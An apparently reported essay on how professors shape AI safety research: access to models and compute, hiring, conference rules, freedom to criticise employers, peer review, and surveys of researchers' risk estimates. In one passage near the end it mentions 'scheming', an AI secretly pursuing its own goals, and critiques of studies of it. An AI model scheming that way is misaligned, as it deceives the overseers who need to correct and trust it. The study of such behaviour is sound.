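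The limit depends heavily on the topic. Students can study the internal workings of smaller models, look for ways to make a model misbehave, build tests or do theory without training anything large. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from DeepMind to the UK AI Security Institute, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that it was "a bad take" to think most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside a company. He still thinks companies are the easiest place for work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or complete access to the internals of the most advanced models. Irving is about to start a nonprofit, so he has a stake in independent research, but he has worked both inside and outside a company.

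Public programmes help a little. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US scheme that shares computing power and other AI resources, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded a centre to turn the pilot into what NSF calls a sustained national capability. Bruch (2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years. According to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the money pays for running and coordinating the scheme, not for research or new hardware. The share of grant applications that NSF funded fell from 26 to 19 percent in the 2025 financial year, so professors will find it harder to pay for such resources themselves.

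AI companies also give academics free or discounted access to their models, but the students don't always get to use it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten access programmes, six of them run by AI companies. For eight or nine of the ten, the public terms did not establish a clear way for winners to use the award without further approval from their university. In Lavinda's own case, a US university had given no substantive answer 18 days after a request to use a 25-seat award with supervised students. One case is weak evidence about universities in general, but 18 days is a long time in a four-month project, the median length in Hao and colleagues' survey.

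Open-weight models, whose internal parameters are public, ease the limit more because students can inspect and modify them as well as prompt them. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) places it first among open-weight models on an independent index. The best open models are only some months behind the leading closed ones, so students can study fairly recent behaviour. Running such a model probably takes more than four GPUs, but the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. An experiment that is too expensive in a student's first year may therefore become affordable before they graduate.

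Neither development gives students access to unreleased models or to the way a company trains them. According to the MATS Research interviews, outsiders cannot study how companies build safety measures into commercial models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four outside organisations that will work within the company (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), none of them a university. A company job does not guarantee access either, since some employees told Transformer they have little more access than academics do. A student who needs this access will probably have to get it through an internship or a later job, and the company then deserves part of the credit for the training.

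## How professors influence what other AI researchers take seriously

Professors can also influence researchers they never train. They design courses, choose new colleagues, review papers, help write conference rules and make public statements that carry a university's name. This has probably helped make AI safety respectable, but rapid progress in AI would have changed many minds anyway.

Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently, most academics dismissed AI safety as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone who wants to recruit them to a religion. The subject is now popular with students. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

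A few established academics drew early attention to AI safety. Bostrom's 2003 paper popularised the thought experiment of an AI that makes paperclips at any cost, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley. But many of today's prominent safety researchers say they joined the field because of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the risks from outside the universities. The jump in applications also came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A student who applied in 2024 had almost certainly used a chatbot, whether or not they had heard a professor lecture on AI safety.

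A professor who defended AI safety in 2016 probably changed more minds than one who takes it up now, because few others were defending it then.

### Courses and hiring

Professors who teach courses decide which problems hundreds of students first meet as a normal part of computer science. In the 2020 edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Peter Norvig argue that building machines to pursue a fixed objective is a mistake, because people can rarely specify everything they want. Students all over the world learn AI from this book, but it is hard to say how many chose a different research topic because of it, and a chapter influences students much less than a supervisor does.

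Compulsory courses probably change more minds than optional ones. Before a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similar disaster. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, whereas AI researchers had given a median of 5 percent to a similar question in 2023. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in between, but most of the gap is probably due to who chose to attend. An optional course on AI safety is likely to attract the same kind of person. A week on the subject in a required machine learning course also reaches students who would never have chosen a course on AI safety.

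Professors also vote on whom their department hires. Boston University, for example, has hired Saphra, who studies interpretability. Students gain a supervisor from an appointment like this, and young researchers see that they can make a career of the subject. The appointment does not show that any particular professor's influence was decisive, since a department may hire someone because their field is popular.

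Students and funders also influence what professors take seriously. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand from students had pushed some language researchers into mechanistic interpretability, a branch of Saphra's field. They listed the attractions: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

### Reviewing and conference rules

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where other researchers review the papers. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, asks reviewers to judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is significant. Its organisers call the second judgment entirely subjective. A reviewer who thinks AI safety is a serious subject can therefore help a paper that a sceptic would reject, and authors soon learn which topics get accepted. But each professor reviews only a handful of papers, and company researchers review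 too.

Conference organisers have more power because their rules apply to everybody who submits. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required authors to describe the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. Thousands of researchers who had never written about harm had to write at least a paragraph. A year later, the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist. Adding a paragraph to a finished paper probably changes little about the research. The organisers also included company staff, not only professors. Workshop organisers need less from the wider conference because they can choose both the topic and the reviewers. NeurIPS hosted a workshop on machine learning safety in 2022.

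Academics who run conferences can set strict rules for submissions, as a recent case from outside machine learning shows. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now lets each author appear on at most five submissions and requires a video in which authors explain their work. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and the organisers feared receiving more papers than they could properly discuss. The 99 members of the programme committee adopted the rules by a vote after intense debate.

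The limit affects professors with many students most. If seven students each write a paper with their professor, the professor has to hold back two of the papers or let the students submit them without the professor's name, unless the committee grants an exception. Submissions still roughly doubled, though there might have been more without the limit. STOC has listed 1,665, after about 800 in each of the two previous years. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600.

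ICLR chose a looser limit of 20 papers per author. Its organisers find it hard to imagine one person contributing meaningfully to that many, but feared that a stricter rule at short notice would hurt junior members of large research groups, who can't always control which papers list their professor as an author. Another rule makes professors more important. An author may submit only one paper with no author qualified to review for the conference, so a new student submitting two papers needs an experienced coauthor on at least one. The organisers acknowledge that this may tempt senior researchers to add their names to papers they did not work on.

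### Public statements

Professors can also lend a university's standing to a list of research priorities, as with *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning at the University of Montreal, sat on its 14-member steering committee. The committee and the conference participants commented on several drafts, and the final version covers the points they broadly agreed on. Such a list can help funders decide what to support and newcomers find a topic. But the participants also included AI developers and government representatives, so professors deserve only part of the credit for any effect it has.

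Academic standing probably matters most with readers who distrust the AI safety community. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* describes a test in which about 28 machine learning researchers rated each of several texts. One participant in the discussion of the results hoped to find or write a text that would persuade this audience and also state the most pressing concerns directly. A professor who publishes in ordinary machine learning has a better chance of doing both than an unknown forum poster.

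### Whether professors speak more freely

Krueger's 2021 argument for academia relied partly on the freedom to speak, and accounts from former OpenAI staff support it. One told Transformer that the company's publication review was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications and commented mostly on appearances. The review also affected which projects people started, because nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company may block. Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

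In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that it dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. Korbak was reportedly told that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

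The public evidence does not settle who is right, but both accounts show a risk that a tenured professor largely avoids. A university would be very unlikely to dismiss a professor for talking to METR, though the professor would not have had the internal information that made the conversations valuable.

Company employees speak publicly about the dangers of AI. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Some went further in personal comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who described a "deadly race" and called for a coordinated slowdown. This is good evidence that companies don't silence their staff on the whole subject. It is weaker evidence that staff can contradict their employer, because the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive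 and OpenAI's chief scientist.

Employees have also spoken without such protection. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and then warned that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press. Employees can apparently state a general fear fairly safely, but criticism that draws on confidential information is much riskier.

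Professors without tenure are also constrained, because they need papers and grants to keep their posts. According to Transformer, US federal agencies have little interest in funding alignment research, so many safety organisations rely on a few donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to nonprofits, universities and individuals who work on advanced AI. An assistant professor who depends on such a donor has a reason not to criticise the research topics it favours, just as a company's employee has a reason not to criticise the topics the company favours.

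Professors' freedom to speak does not always help the case for AI safety, because those who say what they think may tell their colleagues that some of the fears are exaggerated. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics in this small sample were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

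### What the field loses by avoiding peer review

Many safety researchers outside universities and companies post their work on forums instead of submitting it to conferences. Krueger (2023) summarised several conversations about this in *Publish or perish*. The researchers first said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, then that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and finally that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Krueger concluded that funders should insist on readable results. He also suggested, cynically, that not publishing protects people from competition, because newcomers have to come to them. Some readers found this implausible, since anybody can read the forum posts. Writing papers is slow and often dull, which is enough to explain why these researchers don't do it.

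One critic thought that writing for conferences could cut the research some people do by half or more. The critic also argued that safety-minded professors already explain the field's ideas to machine learning researchers all the time, so others can concentrate on research. If so, these professors' influence includes making other people's work known. A reader on Krueger's side replied that authors do the work of publishing while most of the benefit goes to others, so they will publish too little if they consider only themselves.

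Presenting work as a formal paper can help considerably. A reader who had shown forum posts to machine learning researchers reported that some did not recognise the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others could not judge the claims without mathematics or code. As a compromise, several participants recommended writing a proper paper and posting it online without waiting for a conference. This makes the work easier to find and cite, though it brings less criticism than a formal review.

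Transformer describes what can go wrong when researchers in a field talk mainly to one another. Language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability rediscover existing methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, to the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when scientists who wanted to find language read too much into the animals' behaviour. A small, overlapping group of authors wrote many of the scheming papers. Outside reviewers might catch such mistakes earlier, and their approval carries weight with people who can't judge the work themselves.

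But safety researchers have a good reason to be impatient with conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest ones take about three months. Reviews can also be poor, since some overworked academics delegate them to ChatGPT. A reader of Transformer objected that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference. The charge of insularity therefore fits some parts of the field much better than others.

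### Whether publishing distorts the research

Academic standards can also pull research in the wrong direction. In an online debate about academia's role, one critic argued that the need to publish makes academics study what they can do with current AI systems and choose small problems they can finish quickly. Harder questions about future systems get less attention because nobody knows how to measure progress on them. The critic thought academia might solve the problem in 100 years, but that the world needs a solution in ten.

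The defender of academia conceded that students mostly work on irrelevant problems, but argued that universities and companies together make progress even when most of the people in them are mediocre. Work outside them, the defender said, depends on a few exceptional people and might not survive rapid growth. The history of interpretability offers some evidence for both sides. Academics developed SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions, but much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability came from Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic.

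The critic is probably right about untenured professors and their students, who need publications soon. A tenured professor can take on a slow project, but the students on it still need papers to get jobs. Another researcher often heard that certain safety topics were unpublishable, but found this was rarely true if authors explained the idea carefully and justified their claims. The researcher still thought computer scientists were too dismissive of speculative work. Professors who review papers can partly correct this by accepting careful work on unfamiliar questions.

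### Evidence that researchers changed their minds

The best long-running evidence on researchers' opinions comes from the research group AI Impacts, which in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It kept the questions almost identical, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 replied, or 15 percent of those it reached.

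AI Impacts reported that AI researchers in 2023 expected human-level performance one to five decades earlier than researchers had in 2022, depending on the question. The surveys were only 14 months apart, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. Professors could hardly have moved opinion so far in that time, so the technology itself is the more likely cause.

Estimates of the danger changed much less. The median probability of extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5 percent in both 2016 and 2023 on most versions of the question. The typical researcher apparently did not come to think disaster much more likely, so if AI safety became respectable during those years, it may be because researchers began to see the risk as closer, or as something they could study without embarrassment. AI Impacts did not ask who or what had influenced them.

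The figures have other limits. Different people answered each time, and the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, but those who had given the subject little thought also gave a median of 5 percent. This makes it unlikely that committed safety researchers produced the result, but it also suggests that many answers were quick guesses. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the questions encouraged baseless speculation because they did not specify how extinction would happen.

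*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A single survey cannot show how much opinion has moved or why. To isolate professors' influence, someone would have to compare departments that hired an AI safety professor before ChatGPT with similar departments that did not, and see whether the other researchers there changed their topics.
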